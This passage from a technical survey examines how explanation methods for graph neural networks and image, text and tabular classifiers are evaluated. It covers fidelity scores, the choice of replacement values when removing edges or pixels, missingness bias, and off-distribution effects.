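Explainer B ranks the edges that matter first, and the edges after them add nothing. Explainer A finds more in total but needs half the graph to do it. For someone who wants to look at only a tenth of the edges, B scores four times as high as A, but the area under the curve doesn't show this.

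Amara and colleagues recommend the characterisation score, which combines Fid+ and Fid− at one explanation size. It is the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

Characterisation = (w₊ + w₋) / [w₊ / Fid+ + w₋ / (1 − Fid−)]

At sparsity 0.8, the ten-bond molecule has a Fid+ of 0.55 and a Fid− of 0.50. With equal weights, the score is 1 / (0.5 / 0.55 + 0.5 / 0.50), or 0.52. This is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.50. But the score still depends on the explanation's size. The same molecule scores 0.29 at sparsity 0.9, 0.70 at 0.5 and 0.79 with the whole molecule as the explanation.

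Amara and colleagues compute the score from predicted classes, so Fid+ is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed. This keeps both parts of the score between 0 and 1. With signed probability differences, Fid+ can be negative, in which case the harmonic mean of the two parts has no sensible interpretation.

In their tests on ten real datasets, Saliency had the best overall characterisation score. Most explainers had a Fid− close to zero, but only three had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings, so the combined ranking probably reflects Fid+ more than Fid−. They also report that Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time and records the change, gives better sufficient explanations than Saliency, so a user who cares mostly about Fid− might prefer Occlusion.

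The widely used software library PyTorch Geometric has a function, *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity_curve_auc*, that computes the area under the ratio Fid+ / (1 − Fid−) and cites *GraphFramEx* for it. This ratio rises when Fid− gets worse, so a larger area can mean a worse explanation. At sparsity 0.8 the ten-bond molecule has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.10, which is already above the 1.00 of a perfect explanation. If the explanation alone gave an output of 0.20 instead of 0.45, the ratio would double to 2.20. *GraphFramEx* mentions the area under the "Fid+/(1-Fid-) curve", but the slash may have meant that one score is plotted against the other, not divided by it.

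Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, instead fix the effect and measure the size. They remove edges in ranked order until the predicted class changes, and count the removals up to a maximum of 100. On node classification, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) needed 37 edges on average and GraphMask needed 61. Nerini and colleagues warn that the count varies with the number of edges per node. If the prediction never changes, their formula uses the total number of edges as the count, so a node with six edges would score 6, which looks like a very compact explanation.

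### Comparing explanations of different models

The comparisons so far have used different explainers on the same model. Some researchers want to know which of two models is easier to explain, but they can't determine that from raw scores.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two small models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These weights are the correct importance scores, so the inputs can be ranked perfectly in both cases. Removing the inputs one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. This average is the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), which Samek and colleagues used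 for images. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

The best possible AOPC also depends on how the model combines its inputs. Removing the first of two inputs has no effect if either is enough, as with the two NO2 groups, but has the full effect if the model needs both. In the paper's examples, the best possible AOPC is 0.60 when either input is enough and 0.925 when the model needs both.

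Trained language models differ just as much. Edin and colleagues removed the words of short Yelp reviews in every possible order. The best achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model and far below it for the second. They found eleven published studies that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

Their remedy rescales each score between the worst and best achievable values for that model and input:

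Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both tiny models then get 1 for a perfect ranking. This takes a lot of computation, since a text of 12 words has about 479 million removal orders. For longer texts, a beam search instead builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. Even with five, a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes on a data-centre chip.

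Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explainers. On the news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explainers. Comparisons of explainers on one model therefore mostly hold without normalising. One weakness of normalising is that its upper limit comes from a search for the removal order that changes the output most. If some orders do this by producing strange text, the limit includes that effect.

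Proszewska and Siddharth propose AIM, a set of ten measures for comparing explanations across graph models. They check only the predicted class rather than raw output scores, because models differ in their scales and decision boundaries. Their sufficiency score is how often the class stays the same in random subgraphs that contain the explanation. Their necessity score is how often it changes in subgraphs that lack at least part of the explanation.

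AIM leaves out sparsity. Proszewska and Siddharth argue that sparsity favours conciseness over faithfulness and can reward minimal explanations that omit important features. This is a good reason not to reward small size, but a fidelity curve doesn't do that. It uses sparsity only to compare explainers at the same explanation size.

Without that control, the whole graph gets a perfect sufficiency score in AIM. The necessity score does penalise very large explanations, since removing a few random nodes from a graph seldom changes its class, but the size of the penalty depends on how the evaluator draws the subgraphs. Proszewska and Siddharth also choose the cutoff for each experiment to maximise agreement with the known explanation or, where none exists, the sum of sufficiency and necessity. Two models can therefore have explanations of different sizes, and readers need to know those sizes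 to judge whether one model's explanations are better or only larger.

### The random-ranking control

Removing enough of any input will change the output, so a drop in probability is evidence for an explainer only if it is larger than the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen parts.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi ran this control on a card-fraud detector with 376 features. The explainer ranked the features for each transaction, and Ozechi replaced the top ones with their median values from the training data. Replacing the top feature changed the detector's score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. Replacing the top twenty changed it 12.2 times as much as replacing twenty random ones.

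The explainer's advantage over random shrank between one feature and twenty because the random draws improved, not because the explainer got worse. A random draw of one feature has a 0.3 per cent chance of including any particular important feature, and a draw of twenty has a 5 per cent chance. If Ozechi had replaced all 376 features, the ratio would have been exactly 1. An advantage over random therefore needs to be reported with the explanation size, just as fidelity does.

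Ratios can also make small effects look large. For one retrained detector, replacing the top five features changed the score by 3.6 per cent, while replacing five random ones changed it by 0.19 per cent. The ratio is about 19, but the top five features still account for little of the score. Ozechi tested only one dataset, one type of detector and one replacement value, so the ratios may not carry over to other settings.

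For graphs, Nerini and colleagues built the control into a score called pertinence. They compare an explainer's removal curve with 30 to 100 curves from random orders, and the score is the share of points at which the explainer's curve is strictly lower. A random ranking should get about 0.5. For edges in node classification, Integrated Gradients scored 0.87, GNNExplainer 0.54 and GraphMask 0.43, which suggests that a nearly uninformative explainer can look good on a plot without a random curve. GraphMask may be no worse than random despite scoring below 0.5, because ties count as failures. Pertinence also ignores the size of the gap, so an explainer that beats random by 0.01 at every point gets the same perfect score as one that beats it by 0.50.

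## What replaces a removed edge or feature

A model needs a complete input, so an evaluator who removes a part must decide what to put in its place. An image classifier takes a fixed grid of pixels, and every pixel must have some colour. A graph neural network accepts graphs of any size, so an evaluator can simply delete an edge, but this is also a replacement. Deleting a bond from a molecule replaces "bonded" with "not bonded", because the network processes the result as a complete molecule in which those two atoms aren't bonded.

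Every fidelity score therefore compares the original input with one particular substitute. The value that replaces the removed edge or feature is called the replacement value or, in many papers, the baseline.

### Hard and soft removal of edges

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove edges. Hard removal deletes the edges from the graph, while soft removal keeps the graph's structure and sets the edges' weights to zero.

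Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, illustrate the difference with a node that averages the messages from three neighbours. Suppose the messages are 2, 4 and 9, so the average is 5, and an evaluator removes the edges that carry the 2 and the 4:

- After hard removal, the node has one neighbour, and the average is 9.
- After soft removal, the node still has three neighbours, two of which send zero, and the average is (0 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 3.

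Hard and soft removal of the same two edges move the node's value in opposite directions. The removed messages contribute nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the remaining edge, whose message has a weight of 1 after hard removal and 1/3 after soft removal.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting edges and setting their messages to zero give identical outputs if adding a zero message never changes a node's result and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. Both versions of the graph start with the same node features, so the remaining messages in the first layer are the same and have the same weights. The zeroed messages add nothing, so every node enters the second layer with the same features. The same argument then applies to each later layer, up to the output.

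GIN, a network that adds up its messages, meets both conditions, but many popular networks don't. The table gives the largest difference in raw class score that Di Mauro and colleagues found over all possible removals from one small graph.

| Network | How a node combines messages | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | Sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum version | Sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean version | Average | 0.410 |
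| GCN | Sum, weighted by the number of neighbours at both ends of each edge | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Sum, with learned attention weights that add up to one | 0.715 |

These networks were untrained, so the numbers show only that a difference can arise. To see whether it matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks and built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. One version fades each edge out before the network computes its message weights, which corresponds to hard removal. The other fades the message out afterwards, which corresponds to soft removal. They scored each version's ranking of the edges under both kinds of removal. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network where the two could differ, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal it was built with. With GIN, the scores agreed to within rounding error on all nine datasets.

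An explainer can therefore beat another because its designer and the evaluator happened to choose the same kind of removal. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, for example, silences messages after the network has computed their weights, so an evaluator who deletes edges tests it on a different operation from the one it used. Di Mauro and colleagues kept its rankings fixed and changed only the evaluator's kind of removal. The score changed detectably in seven of the 11 combinations, rising in some and falling in others. Matching the two kinds of removal helped less consistently than it had for Integrated Gradients. When they built a hard-removal version of GNNExplainer, each version beat the other under its own kind of removal in only four combinations.

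"Setting the weight to zero" is ambiguous. *COMBINEX* (2025) offers a proof that a zero weight is equivalent to deletion in a layer called GraphConv. The proof shows that both operations remove the neighbour's message, but it leaves out the layer's division by the node's number of neighbours. The two operations agree if the software recalculates that number from the new weights, but differ if it calculated the number before the weight was set to zero, as in the example with 9 and 3.

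In some networks, an edge with zero weight still passes a message. Amara and colleagues describe a variant of GIN that adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's list of numbers, so the list still gets through when the weight is zero. They removed 90 per cent of the edges from MUTAG graphs, starting with those in the known explanations, and trained such a network further on the reduced graphs. Accuracy fell by 10 per cent with soft removal, which sets the weights to zero, and by 28 per cent with hard removal, which deletes the edges, though another passage in the paper gives the hard-removal figure as 18. They prefer hard removal because soft removal can leave messages in place. The choice can also change which explainers rank highest.

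Hard removal can split a graph into pieces that no longer exchange messages, and it can leave a molecule that breaks the rules of chemical bonding. Soft removal keeps the molecule intact but, as Di Mauro and colleagues note, can produce calculations inside the network that never occurred in training. The right choice depends on whether the question is what the network would do if a connection did not exist, which suits hard removal, or how much the network uses the message that the connection carries, which suits soft removal.

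### Removing nodes

Deleting a node also removes all its edges, so it changes more of the graph than deleting one edge. *EiG-Search* (Lu and colleagues) computes Fid+ by deleting only the explanation's edges, because deleting its nodes could leave other edges without an endpoint and cause unexpected behaviour in the network.

The evaluator must still decide whether to keep nodes that have lost all their edges. For example, nitrobenzene has nine non-hydrogen atoms, and deleting its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds leaves both oxygen atoms with no bonds. Lu and colleagues keep only nodes that touch a remaining edge, so the oxygens are dropped and the pooling step combines seven atoms. Di Mauro and colleagues keep every node, so it combines all nine. If a network detects oxygen atoms regardless of their bonds, its output might change a lot under the first rule and hardly at all under the second.

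Another option is to keep the node and set its features to zero, as SubgraphX does. To score a candidate subgraph, it adds the subgraph to random selections of other nodes and records how much the output changes, with the features of every absent node zeroed. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* justifies this on the grounds that graphs are "very sensitive to structural changes". Zeroing preserves every edge, but if a single 1 in each node's feature list marks its element in a molecular graph, a zeroed node is an atom of no element, and its neighbours still include it when they combine their messages.

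*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compares the two approaches on 15 mutagenicity graphs with at most 14 nodes each. It fits a compact approximation to the network's outputs over subsets of nodes, then compares the approximation's importance scores with exact ones. When absent nodes were given average features, the scores for pairs of nodes matched the exact ones with a similarity of 0.991, where 1 is perfect. When absent nodes were deleted, the similarity fell to 0.886, even though the approximation was allowed to be more complex. According to the paper, deleting nodes changes the routes that messages take, which makes the output vary more from one subset to the next.

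### Pixels, words and columns

For images, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) lists black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred version of the region as common replacements, and finds no clear justification for any of them. A black or average-coloured square hides what was there but adds sharp edges that weren't in the photograph. Blurring avoids most sharp edges but keeps the region's colours and rough shapes, which may be all the model needs to recognise sky or grass. Noise destroys the content but adds a texture rare in photographs.

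In text, an evaluator can delete a word, which shifts every later word forward, or replace it with a mask token, a special symbol that marks a gap. A language model trained with this symbol may have learned to treat it as a gap, but for any other model it is an unfamiliar input. In tables, evaluators often replace a value with the column's average, though an average income combined with an applicant's real age and job may describe a highly implausible person.

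Zero has a specific weakness, which is easiest to see in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Replacing one feature changes the output by:

Change = weight × (original value − replacement value)

If the original value is already zero, replacing it with zero changes nothing, however large the weight. In the digit images of Bach and colleagues, for example, black gaps distinguish a 3 from an 8. An evaluator who "removed" those pixels by painting them black would conclude that they don't matter. Amara and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hsieh and others, point out more generally that removal tests favour parts whose values are far from the replacement. With soft removal on graphs, the tests favour edges with large weights, even if some edges with small weights are essential.

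Changing the replacement moves this blind spot but doesn't get rid of it. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour, because Integrated Gradients usually measures importance relative to a black image, and a black replacement would match that baseline. This seems sensible, but the test now can't detect reliance on pixels that already have the average colour.

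### How much the replacement changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much these choices matter for images. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with more than 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. The classifier, photographs and explanations stayed the same while they changed the replacement. They used 11 replacements in all:

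- a single colour: zero, a random colour, or the dataset's mean or median colour
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- material from the image itself: its average colour, or its pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- scrambled frequencies: a random rearrangement of either the strength or the position of the image's coarse and fine patterns.

The ranking of explainers by deletion score changed substantially with the choice of replacement, so someone who wanted a particular explainer to rank first could probably find a replacement that favoured it.

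Over 14,000 explanations, insertion scores ranked the explainers much more consistently, with the ranking staying fairly steady across the 11 replacements. The insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, so its early steps use images that look nothing like photographs. Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. They suggest that insertion rewards whichever explainer needs the fewest steps to produce an image that is no longer strongly off-distribution. If so, the rankings agree because all the replacements start the test with strongly off-distribution images, and the agreement is poor evidence that the rankings are right.

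The test on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches, used nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion rankings were about as unstable as on the ResNet50, and insertion rankings were less stable.

Blücher and others had earlier proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, hoping that the effects of the replacement would cancel. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten replacements and 12 explainers, and the ranking still depended on the replacement. They argue that earlier tests looked stable because they included no replacements that remove a lot of information. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the difference between the two scores, but computes it with two kinds of replacement because of this sensitivity. Using two is better than relying on one, but agreement between them is only weak evidence that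 other replacements would give the same result.

### Two winners in a model with two features

Picard and colleagues show that the same disagreement occurs in a linear model, so it does not require the complexity of a neural network. An example with invented numbers shows why. The model's output is 3 × A + 1 × B, and the input has A = 1 and B = 5, so the output is 3 + 5 = 8.

Replacing A with zero changes the output by 3, and replacing B with zero changes it by 5. With noise, the evaluator instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature. That number averages 0.5, so the output changes on average by 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, regardless of the feature's own value.

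| Replacement | Change from A | Change from B | Ranking with the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | 5.0 | B first (5 + 8 = 13, against 3 + 8 = 11) |
| Added noise | 1.5 | 0.5 | A first (1.5 + 2 = 3.5, against 0.5 + 2 = 2.5) |

Each total is the change after one removal plus the change after both. In a model with more features, the change from the first feature removed counts at every step, the change from the second counts at every step but one, and the change from the last counts only once. The total is therefore largest when features are removed in order of the change each one causes, largest first. That order follows weight times input when removed features are set to zero, and weight alone when noise is added to them.

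Different explainers produce these two orders. Saliency returns the gradient, which in a linear model is the weight, so it ranks A first. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, does the same. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the input and ranks B first, as do Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE when they use zero for missing features. An evaluator who replaces removed features with noise will conclude that Saliency is best, while one who replaces them with zeros will conclude that the four methods that rank B first are better.

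Picard and colleagues make a slip in stating the noise result when they claim that ranking by weight minimises the deletion score, which is the sum of the outputs after each step. Noise between 0 and 1 is positive on average, so here it raises the output from 8 to 9.5 or 8.5, and ranking by weight maximises the score instead. Their result is correct if the evaluator measures the size of the change, as in the table, or subtracts the noise. Either way, the order depends only on the weights, so their main point still holds.

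Off-distribution inputs can't explain this disagreement, because a linear model applies the same weights to every input. Both procedures are correct, but one measures how much a feature's value changes the output compared with a value of zero, and the other measures how much the output responds to a small change in that value. Even if a model behaved well on off-distribution inputs, we would still have to choose which of these an explanation should report.

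### Removing information and staying near the data

Picard and colleagues proposed that a good replacement should remove the information in the region it covers while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores shrank as the replacement spread across the image. They measured closeness by the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image, using the network's activations at the layer before the output. This distance reflects how unusual the image is for that network, which may differ from how unusual it looks to a person.

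None of the usual replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. Another check was to give a ResNet50 an image made only of the replacement. A neutral replacement should produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but the classifier confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements.

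A region that looks empty to people may not be empty to a network, so Picard and colleagues conclude that each network needs its own replacement. They also want each network's replacement to be the same for every image, because a fill generated from the surroundings can restore the evidence that the evaluator meant to remove.

One method searches for an image that makes all the activity in the layer before the output zero, so that the output depends only on the final layer's biases. To keep the image from looking too artificial, the search fixes the strength of coarse and fine patterns at the dataset average and adjusts only their positions. The images it found for nine ImageNet models differed greatly from one another. Using these images as replacements gave a better compromise than the standard replacements, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data.

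Some of that success follows from how Picard and colleagues built the image. Zero activity before the output layer leads almost directly to small class scores, which is their measure of removal. It also limits the distance to the nearest training image, since that distance can't exceed the size of the smallest activity that any training image produces. The search may also stop at a poor solution, as they acknowledge. Even if the whole image is neutral, its pieces may not be, and an evaluator pastes those pieces into photographs, creating new edges and combinations. A better compromise on these two measures doesn't yet show that the image helps rank explainers more accurately.

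### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues showed in 2022 that a replacement can act as evidence for a class. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. When half of each image was blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. They called this effect missingness bias.

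Predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the photograph. The bias also affected explainers that work by removal. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than random regions would. They then blacked out the regions ranked highest by LIME on the same network, by LIME on a copy with a different random start, by LIME on a vision transformer, and by a random ranking. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the removal test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

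Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so an evaluator can leave some patches out and put nothing in their place. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer mostly kept its predictions when patches were left out, and that its own LIME explanations clearly beat those from the other three sources. Training the ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also restored the difference between real and random explanations.

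The problem also affects medical images, text and tables. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) replaced removed parts with black patches in images, the placeholder word "UNKWORDS" in text and column averages in tables. They measured the bias as the change in how often the model predicts each class after removal. Blacking out patches of brain scans shifted a vision transformer's predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Other replacement values helped on some datasets and not on others. XGBoost, a common model for tables, has built-in support for missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two datasets.

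Their remedy leaves the model and the replacement unchanged and fits a linear adjustment to the class scores so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the originals. This greatly reduced the shift. However, the adjustment is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the missing patches contained the tumour. In those cases "healthy" may be a reasonable response to what is left of the scan, and correcting it could hide the model's reliance on the missing patches, which the removal test is meant to find.

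## Why a change in output can have two causes

When Jain and colleagues covered parts of photos with black squares, the classifier's predictions shifted towards "maze" and "crossword puzzle". A better replacement for the covered parts can make such failures rarer, but the underlying problem isn't specific to squares or photographs, because it comes from the limits of what training guarantees.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives the argument for graphs, roughly in these steps:

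1. The model is accurate on typical graphs. Averaged over the graphs that occur in the data, its probabilities are close to the true ones.
2. Reduced graphs are often untypical. An NO2 group on its own, for example, is far smaller than the whole molecules in MUTAG.
3. Graphs that almost never occur have almost no weight in the average in step 1, so the model can be accurate whatever it outputs for them.
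4. The model's output for a reduced graph therefore need not reflect what the remaining parts indicate about the label.

The four steps establish only that the output may mislead, because a network can also generalise well to graphs it has never seen. An evaluator who sees a large drop can't tell from the drop alone whether the network has generalised well or the output is misleading. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) point out in *F-Fidelity* that Fid+ can therefore be high even for a poor explanation. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem in causal terms, treating the shift from full graphs to subgraphs as a confounder that distorts the measured effect of a subgraph on the prediction.

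### Splitting the drop

The argument can be made exact. Let G be the complete graph, R the reduced graph, and f the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for G. Now consider all the realistic complete graphs that contain R, and average the model's output over them, counting common graphs more heavily than rare ones:

f̄ = average of f(H) over realistic graphs H that contain R

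This is the model's average output when all we know about a graph is that it contains R. The drop that the evaluator records then splits into two terms:

f(G) − f(R) = [f(G) − f̄] + [f̄ − f(R)]

The term f(G) − f̄ measures reliance, which is how far the output falls when the removed part becomes unknown but the graph stays realistic. The term f̄ − f(R) measures the off-distribution effect, which is the gap between the model's usual output for graphs containing R and its output for R alone. The fidelity curve shows only the sum of these two terms.

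In the invented ten-bond molecule at sparsity 0.8, removing the top two bonds lowered the output from 0.95 to 0.40. Suppose that realistic molecules containing the other eight bonds get an average output of 0.75. The drop of 0.55 is then 0.20 of reliance and 0.35 of off-distribution effect, so most of it comes from the strangeness of the broken molecule. Other values of f̄ would fit the same two outputs equally well:

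| f̄ | Reliance | Off-distribution effect | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.55 |

To find the right row, the evaluator would need to know how common each realistic molecule containing those eight bonds is. Nobody knows this for real molecules, so the evaluator has to estimate f̄, which introduces errors of its own.

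The off-distribution effect can be negative, as the last row shows, and it then hides the network's reliance on the removed bonds. Suppose the two bonds are essential and f̄ is 0.30, but the network gives the broken molecule 0.90. Reliance contributes 0.65 to the drop and the off-distribution effect contributes −0.60, so the total drop is only 0.05. An explainer could get a similar score by picking two irrelevant bonds.

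This may have happened with one graph from BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset used in *Towards Robust Fidelity*. Each graph in the dataset is a random 20-node graph with either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached, and the attached pattern determines the class. Deleting the whole pattern from this graph raised the probability of the correct class by 0.012. The leftover random graph could have come with either pattern, so an accurate network's f̄ should be about 0.5. If the original output was 0.95, for example, the drop of −0.012 splits into 0.45 from reliance on the pattern and −0.46 from the off-distribution effect.

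Comparing an explainer with a random ranking doesn't remove the problem. Random deletions also produce off-distribution graphs, but the two effects cancel only if they are equally large. The size of the effect depends on which edges are removed, and an explainer may consistently select edges whose removal makes the graph especially unlike the training data.

### A classifier that makes no errors

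The off-distribution effect can occur even when the model makes no mistakes. *Towards Robust Fidelity* describes a task in which a graph has *n* nodes and each possible edge is present with probability *p*. Some of the graphs also contain a cycle through every node. The label is "yes" if the graph has this cycle and at least n²p/4 edges, about half the usual number.

With 100 nodes and p = 0.5, a graph has about 2,475 random edges, so virtually every graph meets the minimum of 1,250, and in practice the label depends only on the cycle. Suppose a classifier follows the rule perfectly and an explainer correctly returns the cycle. The cycle alone has 100 edges, far below the minimum, so the classifier's output falls from 1 to 0 and the explanation gets the worst possible Fid− for that graph. But f̄ is 1, because practically all realistic graphs containing the cycle are labelled "yes". Reliance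 on the removed edges is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the off-distribution effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

Removing the cycle also lowers the output to 0, so Fid+ minus Fid− is zero for this perfect explanation. The paper's further claim that a random explanation with at least n²p/4 edges can score above zero seems to be a mistake. If the edges are split in half at random, the entire cycle almost never falls in either half, so the classifier outputs 0 for both and the difference is again zero. Plain fidelity still fails to separate the perfect explanation from a random one in this example.

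### Why graphs are prone to this

An evaluator can darken a pixel by 1 per cent but can only keep or delete an edge in a graph. Deleting one bond can open a benzene ring, cut a molecule in two, or leave a carbon atom with three bonds when it needs four.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, give an example with a network that detects cliques, groups of nodes that are all connected to one another. They scored edges by occlusion. The top-scoring edge was outside any clique, but removing it split the graph in two, and the network had been trained only on connected graphs. They think the output changed because the split graph was unlike the training data. On that reading, the drop in the formula is large, but reliance on the edge accounts for little of it.

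They also measured how often explainers find the right edges. Their synthetic graphs were random trees with either cycles or cliques attached, and a network told the two classes apart with 99 per cent accuracy. For cliques, 86 per cent of occlusion's top edges were correct, against 58 per cent for random guessing. For cycles, the figures were 39 and 41 per cent, so occlusion was no better than chance. A method that compares each graph only with other real graphs scored 99 per cent on cliques and 78 per cent on cycles. This fits the idea that broken graphs mislead occlusion, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

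Faber and colleagues connect the problem to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to force a wrong prediction. Attackers of graph networks look for the few edges whose addition or deletion changes the output most. An explainer that searches for edges with a high Fid+ does much the same thing, and it may find edges whose removal acts as an adversarial attack instead of edges the network normally uses.

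Keeping only the explanation is even riskier, because the important part of a molecule is often tiny. An NO2 group has two bonds, so keeping only that group in a molecule with 30 bonds means deleting 28. For one MUTAG molecule in *Towards Robust Fidelity*, keeping only the accepted chemical group lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.627. Either the group wasn't enough for this network to predict the class, or the network couldn't process a lone group reliably.

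In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues compared the vectors that a network produces for MUTAG graphs after its pooling step. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of the original toxic molecules. The paper presents a plot of this as an illustration of the off-distribution problem. However, the plot is as ambiguous as the drop in output. If the network relied on evidence outside the explanation, losing that evidence would also make a toxic molecule look non-toxic.

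### How the risk moves along the curve

Fid− is most exposed to the off-distribution problem at high sparsity and Fid+ at low sparsity, because that is where each score's graph has lost the most edges. At sparsity 0.9, for example, the Fid+ graph has lost a tenth of its edges and the Fid− graph nine tenths.

*Towards Robust Fidelity* includes a simple mathematical model of this risk. Let d be the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph. The trained model is assumed to agree with the best possible classifier with probability:

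(1 / (d + 1))^δ

The constant δ (delta) sets how quickly reliability declines with distance. With δ = 0, reliability does not decline. With δ = 0.2, a graph two edges away from the nearest typical graph has a reliability of (1/3)^0.2, or 0.80. The table uses this value for the ten-bond molecule, assuming that no typical graph is closer to the reduced graph than the original molecule is.

| Sparsity | Bonds missing for Fid+ | Agreement | Bonds missing for Fid− | Agreement |
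|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.80 |

Much of the loss comes early. The first missing bond lowers agreement by 13 percentage points, while the ninth lowers it by about one. If the model is roughly right, Fid+ is unsafe even at its safest end, which matches the observation that one deletion can break a ring.

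The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and the right δ for a real network is unknown. Oddly, the formula also makes agreement fall towards zero as the distance grows. In a two-class task, agreement drops below 0.5, which is worse than tossing a coin, beyond 31 edges if δ is 0.2 and beyond three edges if δ is 0.5. Reversing the network's answers on these unfamiliar graphs would then make them right more than half the time. The formula is more believable at short distances, where the paper uses it to justify a test that removes only a small random share of the edges.

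Counting edges is crude too, because it treats losing a bond that holds a molecule together the same as losing an outer bond. And d is the distance to the nearest typical graph, which need not be the original. A fragment missing many bonds could therefore have a distance of zero if it is itself a common small molecule.

The paper offers some evidence that distance grows with the number of deletions. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each BA-2motifs graph to two numbers. The correct explanations and the leftover graphs both formed groups clearly apart from the complete graphs, while graphs that had lost only a tenth of the explanation's edges did not. But the autoencoder is separate from the classifier, so a graph that it places far from the others may not be equally unusual for the classifier.

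### It is still the model's behaviour

One reply is that the model really does produce these outputs. Its weights are fixed and only the input has changed, so removing the edges caused the entire drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this for a single trained model and consider it a mistake to say that we don't know what caused the drop.

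Removing bonds from a molecule can lower the network's output by taking away evidence or by producing an input that the network handles erratically. These causes are worth separating because they have different implications. If the bonds supplied evidence, they should affect the output for other molecules too. But we learn little about how the network treats whole molecules if the output fell only because the molecule was broken. Both causes may matter to someone who expects the network to receive damaged graphs in use, for example because fraudsters can delete links from a payment network.

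Hase and colleagues object to off-distribution inputs for a different reason. Training determines what a network does on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, its output also depends on its prior (the tendencies it had before it learned the task) and on the random numbers that set its initial weights. For example, two text classifiers might differ only in those random numbers and agree on every ordinary review. If neither saw the mask token in training, they may react differently to a review with half its words masked, and so receive different explanations for the same prediction.

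Readers will usually take such an explanation to be about what the classifier learned from its data. Hase and colleagues call explanations that don't fit this expectation socially misaligned. In their experiments, explanation scores changed when the models had also been trained on reduced inputs, as we would expect if the original scores partly reflected unfamiliarity with those inputs. Their point holds despite the reply, because even an accurate report of how one network reacts to a masked review can mislead people about what it learned.

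### True to the model or true to the data

A more serious objection to f̄ itself is that averaging over realistic inputs can give credit to a part the model doesn't use, if that part is correlated with one it does use.

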